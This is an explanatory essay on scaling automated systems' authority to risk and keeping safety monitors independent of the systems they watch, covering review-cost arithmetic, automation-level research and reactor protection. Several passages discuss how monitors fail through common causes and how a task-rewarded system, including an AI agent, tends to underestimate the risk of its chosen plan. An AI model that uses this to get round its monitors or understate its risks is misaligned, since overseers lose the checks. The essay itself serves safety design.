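# Scaling automated authority to risk, and keeping monitoring separate from action

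## The two principles and the reasoning behind them

Automated systems move money, dose patients, adjust the flight of aircraft, rewrite software and shut down power plants. Whoever deploys such a system has to decide how much it may do without approval and what will stop it when it goes wrong. Two design principles recur across fields that otherwise have little in common, namely scaling a system's authority to the risk and keeping monitoring separate from action.

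Graduated autonomy is the principle that a system should have less authority when the risk is greater. Authority means what the system may do without a person's agreement, which can be far less than what it is able to do. Risk depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and whether anyone could undo it. Good evidence that the system rarely makes mistakes can justify giving it somewhat more authority.

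The principle of separation is to build the safety monitor so that whatever makes the acting system fail is unlikely to disable the monitor as well. The acting system carries out the task and changes something in the world. The monitor watches the acting system, or its surroundings, for danger and can warn, block or stop.

An ordinary bank card illustrates both principles. In many countries a shopper can tap the card to buy a coffee, has to enter a PIN to buy a television, and may have to speak to the bank before sending the deposit on a house. The card network could move all three sums equally easily, but its authority to do so on its own shrinks as the sum grows. Fraud-detection software scans the payments and can block one, and banks generally keep it separate from the software that moves the money. If a payment looks like theft, the bank freezes the card within seconds without consulting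 anyone, and the customer has to call to unfreeze it. The freeze seems to conflict with graduated autonomy as just stated, because the bank responds most automatically when the situation is most alarming.

### Levels and stages of automation

The usual vocabulary for degrees of authority comes from underwater robotics. As divers reached the limits of safe depth in the 1970s, remotely controlled vehicles with mechanical arms were replacing them, and engineers had to decide how much of the arm's work to leave to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, defined a scale of ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts with complete independence.

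*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 Human Factors Design Standard, gives a later wording of the ten-level scale. At level 1 the system "offers no assistance". It lists all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and only one at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the user approves, and at level 6 it gives the user "a limited time to veto" before acting. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the user, at level 8 it reports only if the user asks, and at level 9 it reports only if its program classes a report as necessary. At level 10 it acts without human intervention.

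The step from the fifth level to the sixth is large, though the levels look evenly spaced. At the fifth level the system acts only if the user approves, while at the sixth it acts unless the user objects. A supervisor who steps away therefore blocks every action at the fifth level and none at the sixth.

Designers have been revising the ladder ever since. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) borrows a recent version for AI agents from earlier work. This version has five levels, each named for the role left to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

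A single scale of automation cannot describe a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can be highly automated at one stage and mostly manual at another. In a hospital, for example, a scanner may collect images by itself and software may mark the suspicious spots, while a radiologist decides what they mean and a surgeon operates.

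Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design mainly by how it affects the performance of the people working with it, which experimenters have since tested at each stage. Their secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Those consequences matter most at the two later stages, because a faulty analysis does no harm until someone or something acts on it. The FAA made this idea a rule that the machine should do no more than recommend one option, the fourth rung of the ladder, when a task is risky or its outcome uncertain. Errors at the earlier stages can still affect a decision that is formally left to a human. If the software fails to mark a spot, for example, the radiologist may never look at it.

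### When review is worth its cost

The FAA's rule indicates which way to adjust a system's authority as risk rises, but not how much risk should require human permission. Almost every action carries some risk, so a system that asked permission for all of them would save no work. A simple calculation shows where to set the threshold.

Suppose an acting system makes a mistake in some fraction of its actions, the error rate. A reviewer who looks at each action beforehand catches some share of the mistakes. Each mistake that gets through costs a certain loss, and each review costs something too, in wages and delay. On average, then, reviewing one action avoids a loss of error rate × share caught × loss per mistake, and review pays when

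error rate × share caught × loss > cost of review.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves the same rule in another form. If *q* is the chance that the machine's output is right, *r* the chance of an error remaining after review, *c* the cost of review and *L* the loss from an error, review has the lower expected cost exactly when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every kind of item. At 99% confidence, a system can accept a customer's middle name without review but perhaps should not accept an account number.

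If 1% of automated actions are mistakes, a reviewer catches half of them, and each review costs $2, then reviewing an action prevents, on average, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the loss a mistake would cause. Review is therefore worth its cost only when that loss exceeds $2 ÷ 0.005 = $400, and actions with less at stake should run without review. If the reviewer catches only one mistake in ten, the threshold rises to $2,000.

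With the second figure, a worse reviewer justifies more autonomy for the machine, perverse as that may look, because each review still costs $2 but provides only a fifth of the protection. By this arithmetic, an organisation with poor reviewers should stop paying for reviews of $1,000 actions and spend the money on something that works better, such as a way to undo those actions.

Reviewers can also introduce errors by "correcting" actions that were right. If the reviewer who catches half the errors also spoils one good action in 250, the threshold rises from $400 to about $1,900. A reviewer who introduces as many errors as he removes is not worth paying for at all.

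The share of harmful actions that reviewers catch also changes when the designer moves the threshold. People who must approve a long stream of mostly harmless actions tend to stop examining them, which is known as approval fatigue. A firm that sends everything above $400 to its reviewers may swamp them and push their catch rate down towards one in ten, leaving it with a policy that its own figures no longer support. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, Ghanem (2026) predicts that beyond a certain volume, people who audit a sample of actions afterwards will catch more than people who approve each one beforehand. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test, which would be worthwhile.

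The error rate matters as much as the reviewer. If the machine improves tenfold, to one mistake in 1,000, the $400 threshold becomes $4,000. This is the sound part of the idea that a system can earn authority through a good record, but the record must be long. *Financial Document Recognition* calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 trials in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 1,000 times. A clean run of 200 proves very little, and even a long run counts only if the trials are independent of one another. Processing 3,000 invoices on one supplier's template is closer to repeating one trial 3,000 times.

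### Harm that no one can undo, and harm that adds up

The review rule treats the loss from a mistake as one known number, but for some actions the loss depends mostly on what happens next. Suppose a wrong change to a customer's account costs $5,000 if it stands but only $50 if somebody reverses it within the hour, and staff reverse 95% of such mistakes in time. The average loss is then about $300, below the $400 threshold, so the system can make such changes alone. If the change can't be reversed, every mistake costs $5,000 and the change needs a reviewer. Ghanem ranks reversibility above every other criterion because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". Reversibility also allows people to check afterwards, when the consequences are visible and checking is easier.

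The rule also works less well for irreversible harm, because averages are a poor guide to losses that someone can suffer only once. If an action has one chance in ten million of causing a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $1, so a review that costs $2 is not worthwhile under the rule, even if the reviewer is perfect. A government might accept that reasoning, but a small company that would not survive the loss might well, and reasonably, pay the $2. Paté-Cornell (2025), writing on risk analysis, makes the general point that defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence is too simple for a decision-maker who gives extreme losses extra weight.

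Designers therefore tend to add hard conditions on top of the arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. An agent should ask a person if the estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent should ask before permanently deleting something even when it is very confident of success.

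Liu and colleagues apply a similar logic to whole systems. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the number of people a failure could reach, and cumulative harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. This rule avoids a problem with averaging. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that under any weighted average, one system can beat another overall while being worse on the criterion that matters most. But long-term memory also scores a 3, so an assistant that can only read public documents but remembers past conversations lands in the same tier as an agent that can make irreversible payments. Applying heavy controls to both would soon tire an organisation's reviewers.

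Small actions can also pass the test individually but fail it in total. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day, each of which loses $3 if it is wrong. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the system loses about $3,000 a day. Reviewing every decision at $2 each would cost $200,000, so it makes sense under the rule to let them run without review. But if a faulty update makes every decision wrong, the system loses $300,000 in a day, even though no single action comes near the threshold.

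On 1 August 2012, a configuration error in new software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, activated dormant code, and the firm's automated trading lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before anyone halted it. Srivastava and Sah (2026) use the case in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* to illustrate a formula in which expected loss is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the severity of the harm. Automation raises the second term, and they show that the best level of automation falls as severity rises, which is a mathematical form of graduated autonomy. They estimate that, in their model, a five-minute halt switch with human approval for unusual order flow reduces the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing before release reduces it to $45 million. These figures rest on assumed probabilities and one accident,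 so they deserve little weight, but they illustrate that oversight competes with ordinary good engineering for the same budget.

Errors can also feed on each other, when one unreviewed action becomes the starting point for the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a small model of this. Let *a* be the share of actions that run without review, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the harm expected from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cost per action is

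*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*).

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review everything when harm exceeds the cost of review and nothing otherwise. If errors do spread, it can be best to review only some actions. The best policy then leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when harm is about a third of the cost of review, 8% when harm is four fifths of the cost, and none when harm exceeds the cost. The paper concludes that full autonomy is no longer the best policy as soon as errors spread, which is a little too strong. Its figures fit a β of about 1.5, and at that value full autonomy is still best for any action whose expected harm is below a quarter of the cost of review.

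Accumulated risk calls for limits on the stream of actions. A cap on the total spent in an hour, or on the number of records a system may change before someone checks, would catch a failure like Knight Capital's, which approval thresholds on single orders would miss. Card issuers in some countries already do this by asking for a PIN after a run of small contactless payments.

### Why the monitor should fail separately

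Besides human review, another check is a monitor, which is often a machine itself. Its value depends on a property that its own test results do not show.

Suppose an acting system fails dangerously once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one such failure in 100. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the failures, harm gets through once in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tasks. The reason to have a monitor is that this multiplication lets two mediocre parts make a rather good system.

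Now suppose that a tenth of the acting system's failures have a cause that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, such as a broken sensor that both rely on. The monitor misses all of these failures and, as before, one in 100 of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, so harm gets through about once in 9,200 tasks, about eleven times the rate given by the earlier multiplication.

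Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or circumstance disables two parts that were meant to back each other up. Improving the monitor's detection does little to prevent it. If the monitor became a hundred times better at catching the failures it can detect, so that it missed only one in 10,000 of them, harm would still get through about once in 10,000 tasks. That is an 8% improvement, and it might take years of work. Halving the share of failures that blind the original monitor, from a tenth to a twentieth, would reduce harm to about one in 16,800 tasks. Past a certain point, money is better spent on separating the monitor from the system it watches than on improving its detection.

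In Ghanem's general formula, the chance of a flaw escaping is the acting system's average failure rate times the monitor's average miss rate, plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to miss flaws in the same situations where the acting system tends to fail. He proposes measuring this effect with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the monitor's miss rate on the acting system's own failures divided by its miss rate on faults that testers planted independently. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the broken-sensor example, the ratio is about 11. A test that used only planted faults would have given the monitor a miss rate of one in 100 and would not have revealed the problem.

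Systems that share no components can still have a common cause of failure, because some situations are hard for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in 1985 that this alone makes separately developed programs fail together. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 programs that different people had written to one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which wrote 48 versions of the same program. Ghanem reports that the failures again clustered, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous, though a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Variety therefore helps a good deal, but much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

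### Ways of keeping them apart

Independence is a matter of degree, and designers can work on several things at once. Each removes some common causes and leaves others.

| What differs | Shared failure this prevents | What can still disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One faulty sensor or false input misleads both parts | Two sensors ice up in the same cloud |
| Hardware | One crash or power cut stops both | The same software on two machines crashes on the same input |
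| Maker | One team's design mistake turns up in both | Both makers work from the same flawed specification |
| Objective | Pressure to finish the task weakens the check | Both parts lack information about a new kind of danger |
| Organisation | One manager with a deadline controls both | Two organisations buy the same product |

The organisational row has the longest history in formal standards. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence. A checker who reports to the developer's boss, or whose budget the developer controls, does not qualify. Ghanem objects that these kinds of independence are stand-ins for the statistical property that matters, and that AI has weakened the link between the two. Two firms can meet all three requirements and still license the same AI model, or train different models on the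 same public data, and so miss the same faults. He proposes measuring the ratio for each pair of systems, and again after every update. This is sound but expensive, and the measurement can only be as good as the set of known faults it is based on.

He also favours monitors that work by a different method. For example, a program that mechanically checks whether software reads outside its allotted memory does not depend on the habits of the AI model that wrote the software. But such a tool covers only the faults its makers thought of, and it cannot detect when the specification itself is wrong. The FAA makes a more modest case for independent checks in its standard. Automation failures often begin with a mistake in the setup, and the FAA notes that a system can check some of its own setup but may need independent equipment or procedures for the rest.

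Even if the statistics came out well, there would still be a reason to separate monitoring from action. A person or system rewarded for finishing a task is badly placed to estimate its dangers. A lorry driver on a bonus for early delivery is the wrong person to judge whether he is too tired to drive, even if he is honest, because stopping would lose him money. Training can have much the same effect on software. If designers reward a system for completing tasks and seldom penalise it for taking risks that happened not to cause harm, the training favours low estimates of risk.

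A system that compares a hundred plans and picks the one with the best expected result will tend to pick a plan whose danger it has underestimated, because underestimating a plan's danger makes the plan look better. Its risk estimates might be right on average across all hundred plans and still be too low for the one it carries out. Ghanem describes letting a system monitor itself as marking one's own homework. A separate monitor that played no part in choosing the plan, and gains nothing when the task gets done, does not have that particular bias.

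A monitor rewarded only for catching danger will block nearly everything, and people will switch it off. Designers therefore have to count its false positives (harmless actions it blocks) as well as its false negatives (dangerous actions it lets through).

### Why stopping is often automatic and restarting is not

Protective actions, which move a system towards a safe state, are often most automatic where the danger is greatest. The bank froze the card automatically, and industrial machines commonly cut their own power when someone opens the guard. These actions are an exception to the plain form of graduated autonomy, which would put a person in charge wherever the stakes are highest.

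The main reason is time. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe Inagaki's analysis of emergencies that leave little time to respond, such as an engine failure just before an aircraft reaches the speed at which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff. In Inagaki's model, automation takes over the task when a person cannot respond effectively in time. The FAA's standard includes a similar exception, advising that automation should not be able to veto a user's actions without a means of override "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision".

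The review rule supports the same conclusion once delay is taken into account. If an accident takes ten seconds to unfold and a person needs a minute to assess it, approval will come too late, however good the reviewer is. A needless stop usually costs much less than an accident. If a false alarm costs $50,000 in lost production and an accident costs $10 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds one in 200. Few operators would stop the plant at those odds if it seemed to be running well and a supervisor was asking about output.

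Restarting reverses nearly all of this. The plant is safe, a few minutes' delay no longer matters, and the fault that caused the stop may still be there. If there is a 1% chance that a restart would lead to the $10 million accident, and an engineer would spot the problem half the time, then having an engineer check first is worth up to $50,000. Ghanem's scheme for computer security lets a machine block a suspicious connection by itself if the block expires automatically, but only people can decide to disable a safety control.

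An automatic stop still depends on a human decision, made earlier when people chose the sensor, the limit and the response. Ghanem calls the result an action envelope, in which an accountable person fixes in advance what the machine may do at speed and within what bounds, and others audit it afterwards. The machine can then act fast on a judgement that people made slowly and carefully, and someone is answerable if the limit was wrong.

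This argument holds only when a safe state is available and the protective action is easy to reverse. Disconnecting a busy server protects other machines but may also take down a hospital's records, so Ghanem lets a machine do it alone only where tested automatic restoration is available. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because it cannot stop. A system that pushes the nose down to prevent a stall will fly the aircraft towards the ground if its sensor is wrong.

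## Laboratory experiments on which part of a task to automate

When a sensor gives an automatic system wrong information, the last defence is often a person who notices the mistake and takes over. Psychologists have been testing how well people do this since the 1970s. Their early experiments compared people with and without automation, which could show that automation made recovery harder but not which part of the automation was responsible. In about 1990, researchers began comparing two or more degrees of automation on the same task, with conflicting results. In some experiments more automation made failures worse, in others it made no difference, and Endsley and Kiris concluded in 1995 that a medium level worked best.

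### Eighteen experiments combined

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) statistically combined the results of 18 of these experiments in a meta-analysis. They counted one system as more automated than another if it did a later stage of the task (choosing an action rather than analysing information, say), did more of the work within a stage, or covered more stages. These criteria can rank systems but can't measure how much more automated one is than another. They also can't rank a system that does a lot of analysis against one that does a little of the choosing. None of the 18 experiments made that comparison, though designers may well face it.

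Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by amount of automation and again by results, treating two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means every step up in automation raised the measure, −1 means every step lowered it, and 0 means there was no consistent relation. The table gives the averages.

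| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was thus associated with better results and a somewhat lighter workload while the machine worked, but with worse results when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

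The benefit in normal operation is the firmest of these results, since 12 of the 16 experiments found one. The loss of awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing and where it is heading, is much less certain, since five of the 11 experiments found that awareness fell, four found no change and two found that it rose. The method also ignores the size of every effect, so a delay of one second counts as much as a delay of one minute. A correlation of −0.34 describes how consistently performance got worse after a breakdown, but doesn't show whether anyone would have been hurt.

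Onnasch and colleagues doubted that a medium level of automation is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk. But they found that the risk appears to rise steeply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

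Their explanation is that people have to keep track of the situation to choose an action themselves. Psychologists have long known that people remember words they produce themselves better than words they read, and something similar may happen in a control room. An operator who reads a machine's diagnosis still has to work out what to do about it. If the machine also supplies the action, the operator can agree with it for hours without building up the knowledge needed in a breakdown.

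The figure of −0.90 deserves less weight than its size suggests. Going by the individual results in the meta-analysis, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both studies. Other evidence for the boundary comes from experiments in which the automation kept running but gave wrong advice.

### When the advice is wrong

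Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which gives the response. The difference between the displays matters with ice because a pilot needs to lower the nose if the wings have stalled but generally needs to raise it if the tail has. The experimenters also varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

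The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar conditions. If a status display wrongly shows ice on the tail, the pilot still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving that way. A pilot with a command display can skip working out a response, and so has less chance to notice the error.

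This result raises a problem for the advice of some human factors researchers that a machine should do no more than recommend one option when a task is risky. The command display stayed within that limit, and the pilots were free to ignore its recommendations, but wrong ones still left them worse off than no help at all. Leaving the final decision with a person limits the machine's formal authority, but the machine can still have a large influence on that decision. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk fields unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

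Designers usually don't need an aid to be perfectly reliable. If right advice improves the outcome by an amount *b* and wrong advice worsens it by *c*, the aid helps on average when it is right more than *c*/(*b* + *c*) of the time. That threshold is 75% if wrong advice does three times as much harm as right advice does good, and 99% if it does 99 times as much. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Wickens and Dixon that an aid may leave people worse off than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70–75%. By the same formula, this would mean that wrong advice did between two and three times as much harm as right advice did good. The ratio is far higher when a mistake can bring down an aircraft, so the aid needs to be more reliable.

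Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied the reliability of automated aids in a simulated military command task. Eighteen people had to decide quickly which targets to engage. They worked by hand, with an aid that only organised information, or with one of three decision aids that helped them choose. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Reliable advice made decisions faster. At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with the decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, it reduced accuracy with both types of aid.

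The boundary therefore showed up most clearly with the better machine, probably because people had learned to rely on it. The better machine can still be a good choice. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives half as many wrong answers as one that is right 60% of the time, so each wrong answer could do twice the damage before the total harm was equal. But when a designer improves an aid, each remaining error is likely to do more harm than an error did before.

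A larger, more recent experiment showed a milder version of the same pattern. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close and what to do. For the others, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six without warning.

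Students with the more automated version took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. But they resolved about as many of these conflicts as the other students, and raised fewer false alarms. A 12-second delay can be trivial or fatal depending on how far apart the aircraft are, so the risk of automating the action depends heavily on the safety margin in the rest of the system.

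### People as monitors

The students in that experiment were busy accepting and handing over aircraft as well as watching for missed conflicts, but in many automated plants the operator's main job is to watch. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this happens because designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to both jobs under those conditions.

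Bainbridge's case against monitoring starts with studies of attention. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings at intervals does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can. A person therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

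Taking over from automation is hard for several reasons. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions. Someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own clumsy control. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could, so the operator has to take over at the worst moment. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

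She based her argument on earlier research and her knowledge of process control. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested part of it. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

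After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had stayed equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. The experimenters called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very well, whatever the automation's reliability. This qualifies Bainbridge's claim, because it shows that people can monitor a machine well for at least half an hour if no other work competes for their attention. The result is only partly reassuring, since half an hour is about the limit she gave, and employers rarely automate a task and then have someone do nothing but monitor it.

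Varying the machine's reliability kept people alert, but it would be a strange remedy, and Bainbridge had warned that artificial failures would lead operators to distrust the system. It would be better to let people see the automation fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that such training changes how people work with automation, yet none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used it. Their participants were less prepared for breakdowns than a good employer's operators would be, which may have made the lumberjack effect look larger than it would be with such training.

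In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

The evidence is mixed on whether too much trust is the cause, as the word "complacency" suggests. Griffiths and colleagues asked their students every three minutes how much they trusted the automation, how hard they were working and how tired they were. Students were more likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed when their trust was above their own average, and less likely when their workload or fatigue was above average. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that rising trust slowed people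 down. If overload is the larger problem, warning people not to trust the machine will help less than giving them fewer other tasks.

### Reactor crews and other professionals

Most of these findings come from experiments on students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) say they think this undermines the findings. Both researchers have spent years running experiments in realistic simulators of industrial plants. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

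The results of the four studies of professionals look quite different from the rest. Their correlations between automation and normal performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1 (the last from Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots), which average near zero. The other 12 experiments that measured this correlation average about 0.66. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found that automation had no effect on that or on anything else it measured. Four small studies can't show that the pattern doesn't apply to professionals, but they give very little support to the claim that it does.

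Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment in which licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. A computerised procedure system gave them either no automation or one of three degrees of it. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how crews performed when something failed.

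Three of the meta-analysis's four authors and a colleague replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020; "DOA" stands for degree of automation). Their main objection was that the automated aid never failed. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, but in the simulator the aid, a procedure system, kept working correctly while a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. A more capable aid that keeps working would be expected to help a crew deal with a broken valve.

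They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off, and that with eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference. They criticized the awareness test because crews were asked how important various readings were, and an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. However, the crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop.

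The objection about the valve seems right, so the experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. It still matters to control room designers, because plants also break while their automation is working, and in this experiment more automation did no detectable harm when that happened. Designers have to weigh plant failures as well as automation failures, and experiments that study only broken automation will make automation look worse than it is. Wickens and colleagues agree that nobody yet knows how far the pattern extends to complex real work, and they call for more studies of the kind they criticised.

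Motorists have years of practice too, but studies of them disagree. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies reported that partly automated driving leaves drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others reported about the same workload as manual driving.

### Whether levels help designers

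A separate complaint is that levels of automation are of little use to engineers, even if the psychology is sound. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US working group on flight-deck automation, which learned that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in many combinations, which did not fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker reviewed two well-known sets of levels and asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did.

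The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, took a similar view in 2012 and recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board was concerned that levels focus attention on the machine, when designers should be working out how people and machines will share decisions and how that sharing will change during a mission.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has questioned the assumption that giving a machine more control must leave a person with less. He treats human control and automation as two separate scales, and argues that good designs can score highly on both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can override the settings. The example is fair but easy, because a photographer who sees a bad picture can take another, whereas a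 pilot following a command display towards a stall may not get a second attempt.

Defenders of levels can answer part of this by giving each stage of a task its own scale, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did in 2000. A camera then scores high on adjusting the exposure and low on choosing the subject. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that separate scales for every stage and function describe each system individually and no longer predict anything about the next one. David Kaber, whose defence of levels prompted their paper, concedes that the predictions have been unreliable. He wants finer models and doubts that researchers should discard levels before they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning object that 65 years is a long time to wait for an idea to mature.

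Their criticism of the levels that carmakers use is more directly relevant to graduated autonomy. That scale leaves out automatic emergency braking, so a car that can brake hard without the driver's input gets no higher level for it. The makers of the scale may have had good reasons to simplify, but a single level will always be a poor description of a machine that has almost no authority in ordinary use and complete authority to stop. The finding about choosing actions doesn't depend on a scale of levels. To apply it, a designer only has to ask who chooses the action, and whether that person would still know enough to choose one if the machine stopped working.

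### What students at a screen can show

Students in a laboratory are good subjects for studying some of these questions. An experimenter can randomly assign them to different aids and make the aids fail at a chosen moment, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the aid. Airlines would not allow this on passenger flights. If people recover more slowly from a failure after just one afternoon in which the aid chose the actions for them, the basic mechanism is likely to be real.

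The experiments probably overstate the size of the effect in some ways and understate it in others. Students new to a task lack the deep knowledge, practised procedures and colleagues that a reactor crew can rely on, so experiments may exaggerate how lost people become. But Griffiths and colleagues gave their students half an hour of manual practice immediately before switching the automation on, whereas a professional may not have done the job by hand for years. A 90-minute experiment also can't test Bainbridge's worry that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would never acquire.

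Automation also fails far more often in the laboratory than in a good industrial system, where a supervisor may wait years for the first failure. The air traffic automation missed one conflict in five because an experimenter needs several failures from each participant to measure anything. In the 1993 experiment, constant reliability dulled people's attention within 20 minutes, which suggests that years of it would be worse, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

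Applying these results to AI assistants requires a further inference. Each aid in these experiments did a narrow job, and the experimenters could separate a display of information from a recommendation. An assistant built on a language model often gives its analysis and its advice in the same paragraph, so it is hard to classify as one or the other. A cautious user could ask for the evidence first and for a recommendation only after forming a view. This is the nearest equivalent to a status display, but experiments would need to test whether people keep doing it when they are busy.

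All of these experiments also gave people enough time to act, and the advice to leave the choice of action to a person depends on that. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge instead wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. Her example was a pressurised water reactor. If engineers could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

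## A nuclear reactor design sent back because control and protection were entangled

A pressurised water reactor has the kind of automatic response Bainbridge wanted, and engineers keep it separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. The control system adjusts power, pressure and water flow to match the electricity the plant has to generate. The protection system compares readings such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits. If one crosses its limit, the system cuts the current to the electromagnets holding the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. The fuel keeps giving off heat long afterwards, so the protection system must also start emergency cooling if normal cooling fails.

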